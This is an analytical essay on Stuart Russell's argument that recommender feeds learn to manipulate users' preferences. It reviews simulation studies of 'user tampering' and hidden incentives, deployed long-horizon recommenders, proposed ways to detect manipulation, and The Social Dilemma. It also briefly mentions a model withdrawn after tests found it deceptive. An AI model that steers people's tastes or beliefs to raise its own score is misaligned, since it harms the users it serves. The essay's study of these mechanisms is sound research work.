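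This makes the third step harder to support. For it to hold, a feed that picks well for each person must get more clicks from people with extreme views than it would have got had they stayed moderate. Predictable habits alone aren't enough. An extremist who reads one newsletter and ignores everything else is easy to predict but gives the feed few clicks.

In October 2021, Russell was still saying that the algorithms brainwash users so that their behaviour becomes more predictable. He told the *Guardian* that the danger was "unfolding now" (Davis, 2021, *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*). Late that year he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to CHAI, the research centre he founded (*Stuart Russell*, 2021). The New Statesman quotes him as saying that these algorithms have more power over what people take in "than any dictator in human history", and that they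 get their reward by making the user more predictable.

In *What is AI?*, a World Economic Forum interview from June 2022, Russell put the argument differently. He said that the way to maximise click-through is to send people a chain of content that makes them "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes later. This version avoids the problem of the user who never clicks. It also drops any suggestion that the feed favours particular political views, and Russell says explicitly that the algorithms don't care what opinions people hold.

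Russell doesn't seem to have regarded this as a correction. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an interview he gave to the Foresight Institute, again describes more predictable users as what the recommender gains, with slightly more extreme content pushing people towards predictability over weeks and months.

### LeCun, Pinker and the wrong objective

Russell and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, argued over the example in 2019, during a Facebook debate about whether advanced AI might threaten humanity. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. LeCun said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell replied that people were giving machines bad objectives all the time, and gave click-through as one example. LeCun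 answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, had stopped maximising time spent in the app about two years earlier, and had also acted to limit clickbait. He took this to show that people can change a machine's objective when problems appear.

Russell said that Facebook's decision to stop optimizing for clicks "makes my point for me". Facebook stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, he argued, so a company full of experts had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

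He was right about that, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks competent engineers never make such mistakes. But the exchange supports only the proxy claim. The fixes LeCun listed dealt with clickbait and with publishers' posts crowding out friends' posts, and the thread contains no evidence that Facebook gave up on clicks because it had found its feed changing people's preferences. The exchange also partly supports LeCun, since the company noticed the mistake and changed the formula. Russell replied that the new objective was presumably just as fixed as the old one. He added, as Harris had, that nobody could switch the feed off because it belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit.

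Russell retold the story the following June, at the end of the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. In his retelling, he asks LeCun why Facebook stopped using clicks, and LeCun replies that they were the incorrect objective. The story depends on that admission, but in the reproduced thread Russell asks the question and answers it himself. LeCun had said something close when he offered the change as an example of fixing objectives when issues surface.

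Pinker never got to respond, because Russell brought up feeds only in his closing statement, after Pinker had given his. But most of what Pinker had said earlier is relevant to feeds. He argued that stories about runaway AI always involve a system with one goal, whereas even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and that no sane engineer would give a machine control of anything important without testing it first.

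Russell called the number of goals a red herring. However many goals a machine has, they add up to one ranking of possible futures, and people will always forget to include something. Nobody who lists human values mentions the colour of the sky, yet most people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Feeds also combine several goals into one ranking and leave something out. X's formula includes fifteen predicted actions, but not whether users are becoming angrier or more foolish.

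To show the limits of testing, Russell cited Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an arithmetic error that billions of trial calculations had failed to catch. Feeds are a better example. Companies test a new ranking formula on some of their users and count what those users do. If the formula were gradually turning people into heavier clickers, the count would go up, and the company would record the harm as a success. Pinker's confidence in testing assumes that the tester measures the right thing, which is the point in dispute.

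When Russell compared the fossil fuel industry to an algorithm that had outwitted humanity in pursuit of profit, Pinker thought there was a simpler explanation. People like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. A similar explanation would work for feeds. People like gossip and outrage, software has made both very convenient, and the companies don't pay for the effect on politics. This accounts for much of what Russell wants to explain without assuming that a machine learns to change people's minds.

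Russell also told Pinker that, under fairly general mathematical conditions, a machine tends to push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme value. getAbstract's summary of the Foresight interview gives this as the reason the problem with feeds is more than an anecdote. The mathematics is real, and the ten-place feed that became entirely liberal because of a 60–40 preference was a small instance of it. But an extreme value is the far end of some scale, and it needn't involve extreme politics. If people who have lost all interest in public affairs watch more videos, the far end is total apathy. Russell still needs his third step to get from the theorem to fascism, and the theorem doesn't show whether a given feed can move people along the scale at all.

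### What did Russell offer as evidence?

Russell's case for redesigning AI doesn't depend on his claims about feeds. In a February 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, he made the case with the examples of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a Google program that had labelled a photograph of a human being as a gorilla. Google had trained the program as if all errors were equally bad. Russell said there that he hadn't heard any objection "that holds together" to his approach, meaning the redesign. A reader could agree with him about that and still doubt his claims about feeds. Some sympathetic readers did doubt them, including Scott Alexander in a review of the book.

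Russell came closest to addressing these doubts in a World Economic Forum interview in June 2022. Asked whether algorithms were destroying society, he first said that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies kept the facts hidden. Users produce trillions of clicks, swipes and likes a week, and outside researchers can't see them. He then said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built".

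This is a considerable retreat from the book, which states as fact that the algorithm learns to change its users. A mathematical model like the calculation with A and B can show what a system would do if people changed in a certain way and the system could learn to exploit it, but not whether either condition holds on Facebook. Russell couldn't prove his claim because of secrecy, but that secrecy isn't evidence for the claim. He reasonably concluded that governments and researchers need to see the data.

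He also gave people a larger role than the book had. He said that a whole industry of clickbait and disinformation had grown up to exploit the algorithms, and that the people in it were the ones who wanted polarisation. In this version, the feed makes users easier to influence and other people decide which way to push them, which is closer to O'Reilly's account of Russian agents than to one in which a machine produces extremists by itself.

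Russell's own remedy is to build machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it by watching what they do. But a machine whose job is to satisfy preferences can also succeed by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. In the interview, Russell called this a failure mode of any such system, including the kind he was proposing. Forbidding a machine to affect preferences won't work, because even reading the *Financial Times* changes what a person wants. Asking the user afterwards won't work either. Russell pointed out that someone whom a feed has turned into a neo-fascist thinks the new views are correct and the old ones were a delusion. He said moral philosophy had no good answer to whether a machine should then serve the earlier person or the later one.

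Russell would need to solve the problem of AI systems changing people's preferences even if feeds have never done what he says. That may help explain why he kept using the story to illustrate the problem, despite such thin evidence.

In 2022 Russell complained that society gave algorithms "a free pass", as it had with medicines before regulators required proof that they were safe. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies trying to build superintelligence must likewise show that it is safe and that it benefits people, although he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. That October he discussed a newer example of misalignment. OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, and Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be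 Impossible* that it was about time. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, adds that he now regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, because it led people to think that the answer was a machine that knows exactly what they want.

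## Could a recommender learn to change its users?

Zach Freitas-Groff, the forum user who doubted Russell's argument, posted his question in April 2021. He wanted evidence, preferably from data, that any system was already changing its users. He suspected that the gain from changing them would be lost in noise and smaller than the gain from serving their present tastes.

One reply pointed him to Facebook, which had used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. The person replying found this worrying, but couldn't tell from Facebook's description whether the system needed to look ahead or whether a simpler one that considered only the next step would have done just as well.

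### When does changing people pay?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes several conditions that Russell's paragraph does not separate. An incentive to change users is *present* if changing them would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if training would lead a capable learner with enough experience to act on it, and *hidden* if it would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it acts on it, which a learner with too little data or capacity may not do.

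The incentive is present in a feed if posts change what people later click on and some of those changes bring more clicks than serving people's existing tastes would. Freitas-Groff's point about size applies here, because if posts barely change anyone, looking further ahead won't help the system. Training reveals the incentive if it gives a post credit for later clicks. To pursue it, the system must also try enough different sequences of posts on enough people to learn which ones work.

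Krueger and colleagues found that giving a model no credit for later rewards does not always stop it from pursuing them, so a feed that learns only to predict the next click may be less safe than it looks. They had a learner play a game against its past self, choosing to cooperate or defect in each round. Defecting always earned the learner half a point more in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. A learner that always defected lost half a point per round, while one that always cooperated scored zero. They set the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, and under ordinary training it defected, as they intended.

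Then they added an outer loop that trained many copies of the learner side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the program compared them, so it kept and duplicated them. With large populations, cooperation often took over, even though each copy still learned only from the current round.

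The behaviour also appeared without an outer loop, in an experiment where a single learner kept a running estimate of each action's value and gave no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it rarely switched actions, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous round's choice.

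Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with 20 learners and a selection step every ten rounds. They assumed that showing an article always raises a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers use the service less if the top article doesn't interest them, so every recommender changed its audience to some extent. With the selection step, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. This held only for recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Among weaker ones, readers' interests changed less with the selection step than without it.

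After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader remained. This affects how to interpret evidence from real platforms, because when moderate readers leave a site, its average reader becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

Companies have an outer loop too, since they test new models on part of the audience and keep the ones that do well. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users in each group. The new model raised a measure of seven-day retention by 0.162 per cent, which the company equated with about a million extra users a day. *PIT* (2026) reports a 24-day test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, where engineers judged the results mainly by time spent and seven-day retention. *TGR* (2026) reports two-week tests on five Tencent services, with over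 a million people a day in each group. A new model that made people keener on the app within those weeks would do well in such a test, even if the model optimised only for the next click.

These figures also weaken Freitas-Groff's point about noise, since a platform that can detect a change of a sixth of one per cent can act on very small gains. But they don't show whether retention rose because the model found videos that suited people better or because the videos changed the people.

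Selection pressure is probably also weaker in companies than in the simulations. The simulated outer loop repeatedly copied the winning learners' internal settings during training. A company compares a limited number of designs, which engineers have usually proposed for some other reason.

### Experiments on simulated people

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested Russell's mechanism directly. "User tampering" is their term for a recommender manipulating people's opinions or tastes to get more engagement later. Their simulated feed shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds.

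Kasirzadeh and Evans built in one way to change people, based on experiments in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised. When partisan users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

The system learned to exploit the effect. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which let it infer their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which by then got more clicks than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The built-in effect didn't apply to centrists, and the system showed them what they liked.

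This is a strange kind of radicalisation, since the feed makes people more left-wing by showing them the right. It also has a cost, and the study's own figures allow a rough estimate of when the cost is worth paying. A feed that shows the strong left user nothing but left-wing posts can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose that each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1 (an invented figure). Seven right-wing posts then bring the chance to its limit, and the expected total is

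$$7 \times 0.1 + 23 \times 0.75 = 17.95$$

If the multiplier is only 1.02, the first right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks immediately and gains 29 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.23 later. To break even, each post has to raise later clicking by about 2.6 per cent, which is a large effect for a single post.

But that threshold depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over a thousand posts, a lasting rise in later clicking of less than a tenth of one per cent is enough to offset the loss from showing the first opposing post. So Freitas-Groff's objection is strong against a system that plans over a few dozen posts, but much weaker against one that plans over months.

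Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the sequence, then only posts from the source with the best click rate. It scored about as well as the manipulative policy. They found this alarming because the learner became manipulative each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy scored about as well. The result also partly supports Freitas-Groff, since manipulation improved the score little. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and so also polarised people.

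Their learner had advantages that a real feed lacks. They chose a simple method that is guaranteed to find the best policy with enough practice, whereas the neural-network versions that companies use have no such guarantee. The learner could also practise on as many simulated people as it needed. The result shows that reinforcement learning will find an easy way to change people if one exists, but whether one exists depends on people. Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), went further and deliberately rewarded systems for polarising simulated users, which is closer to Chollet's fear than to Russell's. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that current methods could do it.

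In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted companies to be able to forecast how a new feed would change people before switching it on. Russell is a co-author, so this is probably one of the mathematical models he mentioned in his interview that June.

Carroll and colleagues represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users' choices less random around two other angles, so a feed could get more engagement from people whose tastes had moved there. Users also tended to drift towards tastes they expected the feed to serve well, a rule taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

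A long-horizon feed drove users away from their starting point and concentrated them in one small region. A short-horizon feed pushed them the same way, but less strongly. When the feed chose at random, users drifted in the opposite direction and stayed more spread out.

Carroll and colleagues then scored the items each user chose against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under the random feed. They also trained versions that were rewarded on all three scores, which penalised a feed for changing people.

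| Feed | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed gets the most engagement of the four. But by their original preferences, its users would have got nothing from what it led them to choose. The penalty fixes most of this but reduces engagement by about 30 per cent. It doesn't settle Russell's question of whether a machine should serve the earlier person or the later one. Carroll and colleagues add the scores together as a hedge.

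The forecasting also worked well. A model trained on records of 7,500 simulated users, each making ten choices, estimated tastes almost as accurately as a method that knew the true rules. On a real platform, nobody could check these estimates directly, because the records show only what people chose.

Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate people. They also write that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell was a coauthor of the paper, which appeared three years after *Human Compatible*.

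### How far ahead do real systems look?

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the notification system that worried the person replying to Freitas-Groff. Facebook had been filtering notifications with a weighted sum of predicted actions, much like the formula for ranking posts. For some types of notification, it replaced this with a neural network that estimates the long-run value of sending or dropping each one. The system is rewarded when the user is active on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sends. Facebook retrained the network every day, and activity rose.

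Facebook used several weeks of data to train a similar system for people who run Facebook pages. How far ahead that system plans depends on how steeply it discounts later rewards, not on the span of its training data, and Facebook didn't publish the discount rate.

The same software includes a tool that helps determine whether such a problem needs planning. It looks for something about the user's situation that the system's actions affect and that also predicts later rewards. If it finds nothing, a simpler method will do. Facebook's engineers were therefore checking for the kind of causal link that preference change requires, but such a link can exist without any change in preferences. For example, someone who has just had five notifications may be less likely to open a sixth, and a system can learn to wait. This system also controls only whether users get a notification, so it might strengthen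 a habit of opening the app but has little scope to push people towards fascism.

YouTube used reinforcement learning to choose which videos to recommend. One early system picked candidates from millions of videos. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week test of another system on a small share of YouTube's users. The existing model scored videos by the immediate engagement they were expected to bring. The new one also counted expected engagement on later visits within "N days", though YouTube didn't say what N was. The two models had the same inputs and basic design, and engagement per session was higher with the new one. The test didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed.

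So Russell was right that companies were using long-horizon methods on feeds by the time his book came out. But YouTube described these systems in late 2018 and 2019, after most of the political upheavals that his argument is supposed to explain. The systems may have been running before that, though by Chollet's account even ordinary deep learning only began to reach news feeds around 2016.

YouTube later put reinforcement learning into regular use. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company launched a new ranking system on the page where people watch videos, and then on the home page and Shorts. For each video, the system estimates the "lift", or how much more reward will follow if the user clicks on it than if they abandon the list. The reward measures how satisfied people are with what they watch, not simply clicks or time. The first version improved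 YouTube's main measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 per cent, and a later change added 0.66 per cent.

A video that makes people want more of the same should have higher lift. Lift can also be high because a video attracts people who were about to watch a lot anyway, if the system's other information about them doesn't reveal this. The system learns from what users did over the past few days, so it can't learn about benefits that take longer to appear. It is also tiny by current standards, with roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers. It could learn that a certain topic tends to keep people watching, but it has little capacity to plan how to change a particular person's tastes.

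The newest recommenders are much larger, and many are generative, meaning they produce recommendations directly, roughly as a language model produces words. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes one on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, where generative models find the candidates for 57 per cent of the videos shown. In a seven-day test, a new version raised time spent by 0.37 per cent and the number of users still active a week later by 0.19 per cent.

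Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, but not necessarily to plan further ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to train the generator to agree with the existing ranking model, not to increase long-term reward. If the ranking model favors short-term results, the generator will too. *HGenPush* (2026) also attributes part of its gains on Kuaishou's notifications to closer agreement with the ranking stage.

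Matveev and colleagues built an alternative for music recommendation that does look ahead. It scores a whole listening session, counting each track nine-tenths as much as the one before, so a track ten steps later counts about a third as much. They tested it on recorded data, not on live users, and it doesn't look past the end of the session.

Few of these companies have published an exact horizon. The clearest limit is in YouTube's newer ranking system, which learns from only a few days of behaviour. That may still be long enough to matter. In the calculation with posts A and B, changing the user became worthwhile by the tenth showing, and a heavy user can scroll past ten posts in a few minutes. But in Russell's account, people move towards extremes over weeks and months. A system that learns from only a few days of rewards can't optimise for a result that far away, although it could get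 there through a series of steps that are each worthwhile within those days.

### How could anyone tell?

*Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a forum discussion of a video on the evidence, includes a short dispute over what Russell's claim means. One commenter thought the interesting part was that the software radicalises people "intentionally". Another couldn't see what it would mean for a present-day model to intend anything. The model's intent doesn't matter if changing people's preferences helps it do well in training, because companies deploy whichever model does best there.

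The reply dropped the word and asked why that particular model does best. Would training still pick a model that recommends as much extreme political content if that content had no effect on how predictable people are? The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks immediately.

If that guess is right, a feed full of extreme posts is not evidence for or against Russell's mechanism. Suppose an extreme post has a 12 per cent chance of a click and a moderate one has 10 per cent. A short-horizon system will show the extreme post, and so will a long-horizon system that has learned that the post makes people click more in future. If the extreme post's chance is only 8 per cent, the short-horizon system will show the moderate post, and only the long-horizon system will show the extreme one. Evidence for the mechanism would therefore be a feed that gives up clicks now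 to get more later, as the simulated feed did when it showed right-wing posts to left-wing users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used the same idea to define user tampering. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would make a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. A platform could approximate that world, though nobody can create it.

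A platform could fit a model of its users to past records, as Carroll and colleagues did, and train two long-horizon recommenders, each on a different version of the model. In one version, people's tastes would respond to what they see. In the other, tastes would stay fixed, though people could still get bored, leave or tire of notifications. Engineers would then give both recommenders the same real histories and compare their choices without showing them to anyone. If the choices matched, the power to change tastes would explain nothing about what this kind of training selects. If they differed, the engineers could check whether the recommender trained on changeable tastes was passing over posts likely to do better immediately in favour of ones the model expects to change people.

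Comparing a short-horizon feed with a long-horizon one, as YouTube did, wouldn't be enough to show that a recommender had learned to change its users, because looking ahead also has innocent uses, such as avoiding clickbait that makes people close the app.

The proposed comparison relies on a model of how tastes change, so it would need a second stage with real people. The platform could randomly assign volunteers to one of the two feeds for several months, then put everyone on the same feed and see whether the groups still chose differently. If the difference vanished at once, that would mean the feeds had changed only what users were offered. A lasting difference could still come from discovery, as in Freitas-Groff's example of someone who finds a new YouTube channel. To allow for that, the platform could introduce each group to the channels the other had found.

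Outsiders can't easily run such an experiment. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback between recommenders and users, notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit experiments on real users, and that simulations depend on their assumptions.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign as part of a content moderation effort meant to do social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, even after it ended. The evidence suggested that this lasting effect came from the recommender, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and shifted their feeds towards different categories. Someone who looked only at people's activity before and after might have concluded that the campaign had persuaded them to like new things, when the recommender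 had mostly learned more about the tastes they already had.

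## How did The Social Dilemma carry the example to a mass audience?

In February 2018, three months after his talk at Stanford, Harris and several other former Google and Facebook insiders launched the Center for Humane Technology. They began with an advertising campaign about tech addiction aimed at 55,000 American public schools. Common Sense, a non-profit that monitors children's media, put in $7 million, according to Benton Institute's *Early Facebook and Google Employees Form Coalition to Fight What They Built*. Common Dreams (2018) quotes Harris telling the *New York Times* that Google and Facebook had the world's largest supercomputers and were "pointing them at people's brains, at children". Harris still described a powerful machine, as he had in his chess comparison, but he no longer mentioned the twenty steps of planning.

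That year he also began working with Jeff Orlowski, who had directed *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, documentaries about melting glaciers and dying reefs. The film-makers say in their FAQ that they saw a parallel between the threats from fossil fuel companies and from technology platforms, which Harris calls "the climate change of culture". They filmed in 2018 and 2019, showed the film at the Sundance festival in January 2020, and added material about Covid-19 that spring. Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* on 9 September.

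The parallel with climate shaped the film's argument. Near the start, Harris lists the usual complaints about technology, including addiction, fake news, polarisation and hacked elections, and asks whether they share a single cause. His answer is a business model that pays companies for attention. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and calculate roughly how much warming it should cause, but nobody in the film attempts anything comparable for feeds. The single cause therefore remains a hypothesis, and some of the problems Harris lists may be largely unrelated.

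Netflix reported that 38 million households watched the film in its first 28 days. The Independent's *American Murder, Enola Holmes, and more* ranks it as the service's second most-watched documentary up to then, behind a murder documentary watched by 52 million households. These figures are generous, because by 2020 Netflix counted any household that watched at least two minutes. FlixPatrol's *What are the most-watched Netflix movies and TV shows* explains that the threshold had until recently been 70 per cent of a film. In *Awareness in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology claims more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries, without explaining how anyone counted them. Even if half of the 38 million households gave up early, the film probably introduced far more people to the idea of a feed as a dangerous AI than Russell's book did.

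### Three men at a console

The film alternates interviews with a drama about a teenager called Ben. One actor plays three AIs, who stand at a console and decide what Ben's phone shows him. Each represents one of three goals that Harris attributes to technology companies: engagement, growth and advertising revenue.

In the transcript that Scraps from the Loft (2020) published, Ben's mother offers to replace his cracked screen if he can go a week without his phone. The AIs notice he has gone and look for a way to bring him back. They compare him with 13,694 people in his area who behave as he does, and calculate that videos from a political movement called the Extreme Center have a 62.3 per cent chance of "long-term engagement". One of them thinks this isn't good enough to lead with, so they send a notification about Ben's ex-girlfriend, which has a 92.3 per cent chance of working, and he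 picks up the phone. Later they feed him the political videos. He skips football practice to watch them, and the story ends at a violent rally where police order him to the ground.

The film portrays recommender systems fairly when its AIs compare Ben with similar people and choose the option with the highest score. The film-makers added planning by having the AIs use his ex-girlfriend to get him back and keep the politics in reserve. They also invented the percentages, which look like measurements because they include a decimal point.

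It is less clear that the AIs mean to change Ben. They want him to keep watching, and his new politics are a by-product, like the drift towards extremes that Tufekci thought she had seen on YouTube. Nothing in Ben's story requires the AIs to have learned that radicals are better customers, as they do in Russell's argument, though a viewer could easily take the story for an illustration of it.

The interviews make a wider range of claims, with very uneven support.

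| Scene | Claim it makes | Evidence it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetisation, describes turning "dials" for users and advertising | Proxy claim | His own experience at the company |
| The three AIs win Ben back | Proxy claim, then harm claim | None, since it is fiction |
| Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, says the product is a slight change in what users do and think | Preference-change claim, with advertisers as the customers | His reasoning about what companies have to sell |
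| Chaslot says YouTube looks for "rabbit holes" and that polarisation keeps people online | Proxy and harm claims | His work on the system, and a count of flat-Earth recommendations |
| Renée DiResta, who studies disinformation, describes Facebook recommending groups about Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory | Harm claim | The recommendations, and one believer who took a gun to a pizzeria |
| Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist, discusses teenage girls | Harm claim | American rates of self-harm and suicide, which rose after about 2010 |
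| Cynthia Wong, a human rights researcher, describes Myanmar | Harm claim | The military's use of Facebook to incite violence, after which 700,000 Rohingya fled |

The proxy claim has the strongest testimony behind it, because people like Kendall worked on the systems they describe. Most of the evidence for harm shows either that a feed recommended something, which leaves open whether anyone believed it, or that something terrible happened while people were using social media. Chaslot says that YouTube recommended flat-Earth videos hundreds of millions of times, but the only convert the film names is the basketball player Kyrie Irving, who later apologised. The link between social media and harm is much closer in Myanmar, but the main actors there were soldiers with a purpose of their own, and software designed to increase engagement at most helped them.

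Harris also cites an MIT study that he says found fake news spreads six times faster than true news on Twitter. The study covered 2006 to 2017, and for most of those years Twitter showed posts in chronological order. It is therefore mainly evidence about what people choose to share, and provides little evidence about what a ranking formula adds.

### "AI already runs today's world"

About halfway through, the film-makers play a clip from *The Terminator*. Harris says that people imagine killer robots when they hear that AI will ruin the world, and miss that "AI already runs today's world right now". Justin Rosenstein, who helped invent Facebook's like button, then says that even talking about "an AI" is only a metaphor. He describes huge rooms of computers running many different programs, some simple and some complicated enough that people might call them intelligent. Rosenstein's description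 is much more accurate than Harris's claim, though probably less memorable.

The interviewees also disagree about who is in charge. Kendall recalls people at Facebook saying that Mark Zuckerberg had the dials and could ask for more users in Korea and get them. Sandy Parakilas, another former Facebook manager, says that humans have "almost lost control over these systems". Jeff Seibert, formerly of Twitter, offers a way to reconcile these views, saying that staff give the computer a goal and it learns to reach it in ways nobody fully understands. On his account, executives control the goal but not the method, which is far from losing control of the system altogether.

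Harris delivers his most dramatic line in a presentation on stage. He says that while everyone was waiting for technology to overtake human strengths, it had already overwhelmed human weaknesses, and that "this is checkmate on humanity". In the film, he seems to be talking about feeds. But when an interviewer called the line an exaggeration, Harris replied that it had followed a section on deepfakes, which the film-makers left out. Deepfakes are a separate danger from the ranking of posts in a feed. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes the exchange and calls the editing misleading.

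Harris is more careful about existential threats than his reputation suggests. He asks how watching one more video could be such a threat, and answers that technology brings out the worst in society, and that a society full of distrust and distraction can no longer fix its other problems. Kendall says his most immediate worry is civil war. Lanier thinks another twenty years of this would probably destroy civilisation, partly because people would fail to deal with climate change. All three extrapolate from the claim that recommender systems cause harm, and their arguments don't require a feed that plans ahead or wants anything.

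### Facebook's seven points

Facebook published an unsigned reply, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*, in autumn 2020. Its seven points vary a good deal in quality.

On addiction, Facebook denies that it rewards its news feed teams for increasing the time people spend. As proof, it cites the 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", which cut use by 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users at the time. The cut is still evidence that the company would give up viewing time, and evidence against the claim that feeds maximise only time. But the score Facebook switched to still measured engagement. In Wiblin's *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), a podcast interview, Harris says that several European political parties complained after the change that their policy documents were reaching fewer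 people and their most divisive posts were reaching more.

Facebook next objects to the slogan that users are the product, and says that it doesn't sell anyone's information. In the film, Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center, likewise calls it a misconception that companies sell users' data, and says that keeping the data and building models from it is worth more to them.

Facebook's point about algorithms is the most relevant to the recommender example. Facebook says that its software is not "mad", that it shows people what is relevant to them, and that Netflix uses an algorithm to recommend *The Social Dilemma* itself. The objection to "mad" is fair, given the film's three men at the console. The Netflix comparison shows that recommender systems needn't be sinister, but Facebook's could still be harmful. Facebook also doesn't address the claim that showing people what interests them changes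 what interests them.

Facebook lists new privacy safeguards and says it forbids businesses to send it sensitive information, such as health records. That wouldn't stop it from inferring such information from people's behaviour, which is what Harris is talking about when he says in the film that companies know when people are lonely or depressed.

Facebook's answer on polarisation is stronger. The company points out that polarisation is older than social media and that most of what people see in their feeds is neither political nor divisive. Both points weaken the claim that feeds are the main cause. But a small minority of users could still see mostly extremist posts, and on a platform with billions of users, even one in a hundred is tens of millions of people. Harris told Wiblin about internal Facebook research, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* a few months before the film came out,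 in which the company's own recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups. That is embarrassing for Facebook, although some of those people might have found the groups anyway, and joining one doesn't show that the feed had changed their views.

Facebook complains that the film leaves out everything the company had done about elections since 2016, including removing more than 100 networks of fake accounts and opening a public library of political adverts. This is a reasonable complaint about balance, but it has less bearing on recommender systems as an example of AI risk, because deleting fake accounts doesn't change which genuine posts the ranking formula promotes.

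Facebook says that it removed over 22 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and found more than 94 per cent of them before anyone reported them. That percentage is a share of what Facebook removed, not of all the hate speech users posted. It would be the same if users had posted 30 million pieces and Facebook had caught nearly three quarters of them, or if they had posted 400 million and it had caught about one in eighteen. Facebook also denies that it benefits from false content, but gives no figures for how much engagement such content brings.

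### Missing people

Facebook also complained that the film-makers interviewed no current employees and no experts who disagreed with them. The Social Dilemma's *The Film* lists 21 interviewees. Several are academics, so the film does include experts, but three interviewees co-founded the Center, and few if any are sceptics. The opposing case is limited to a few lines from a man at a conference in Chicago, who tells Harris that people said similar things about newspapers and television. Harris replies that something is distinctly new this time, and the film moves on.

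Raicu sympathised with the interviewees but thought the drama undermined them. They explain that an algorithm can do terrible damage without ill intent and that it makes choices very differently from a person, but viewers then see three men chatting about whether to "nudge" a boy named Ben. She suspected that some people wouldn't realise the men were meant to be software. One of the men asks the other two whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, and they say no. This is a good joke about proxy objectives, but it makes the omission of Ben's welfare from a formula look like callousness. When a journalist put the same objection to Harris, he said he saw the point and that he was a subject of the film, not its director.

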